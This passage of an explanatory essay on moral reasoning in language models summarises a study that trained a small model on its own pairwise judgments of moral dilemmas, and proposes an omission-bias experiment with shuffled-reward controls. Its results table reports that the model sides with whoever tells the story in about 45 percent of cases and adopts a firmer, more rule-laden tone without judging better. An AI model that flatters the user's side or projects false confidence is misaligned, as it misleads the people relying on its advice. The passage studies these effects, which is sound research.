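| Groups accept more harm for the greater good | Yes, perhaps because stress falls | Yes, in all six models tested | Less weight on moral norms, or more impartiality | The result does, but the explanation doesn't |

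### From one conversation to training

All of these experiments used models with frozen weights, either in single conversations or in groups talking to each other. They measure the starting error e_0 in the recursion for repeated errors, but not the multiplier m.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, came closest to measuring that change. They trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature. A logic program had confirmed that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of the dilemmas. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and then chose the better argument in every pair, seeing each pair in both orders. Its preferences became the reward. Because the judge shared the model's weights, it changed with every update.

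The researchers tested the model before and after training on moral questions from other sources:

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
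| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became firmer and more consistent, but it did not become a better judge of the fables or more independent of the user. Its arguments late in training used "must" and "should" much more often, and when it judged arguments, it favored those words more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. Someone who read only the new answers could easily have mistaken the firmer tone for better judgment.

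De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also compared the judge's preferences with human ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. When both the old and the new judge had a clear preference, they agreed with people equally often, about 82 percent of the time. But the share of pairs on which the judge had no stable preference rose from 33.5 to 47.3 percent. Training had made the model more consistent when it answered moral questions but less consistent when it judged arguments, so testing one doesn't substitute for testing the other.

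The human raters judged the quality of arguments, not whether a moral verdict was right, and the reward didn't come from a constitution. An experiment on omission bias could address both limitations. Before training, a panel of people and the model would answer the same dilemmas, each in versions that separate a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no". The model would also judge pairs of replies in which one advises acting and the other waiting. It would then train on its own verdicts about other dilemmas and take both tests again.

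The panel's answers have to stay fixed so that any change in the model's agreement with them comes from the model. They can't be treated as the moral truth, because people have omission bias too. The researchers should therefore also report how often the model contradicts itself between versions of a dilemma. They can count these contradictions without deciding which answer is right.

At least two copies of the model would need training, one on its real verdicts and one on the same verdicts in shuffled order, so that the rewards no longer match the answers. If B is the rate of omission bias after training, the effect of the verdicts is

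B(real verdicts) − B(shuffled verdicts)

because both copies start from the same weights. A third copy with a frozen judge would show whether it matters that the judge changes. Each version would need several runs, since Zhong's 60 runs from one model ended up so far apart.

The test would also need more dilemmas than Lee and colleagues used. If the rate is about 30 percent, it would take roughly 670 dilemmas for a difference of 5 percentage points between two copies to be twice the typical chance variation, though fewer would do if both copies answered the same ones. If the bias grew only in the copy that trained on its real verdicts, the judge would be the likely cause. If it grew equally in both, the developer should look for the cause in the rest of the training procedure.
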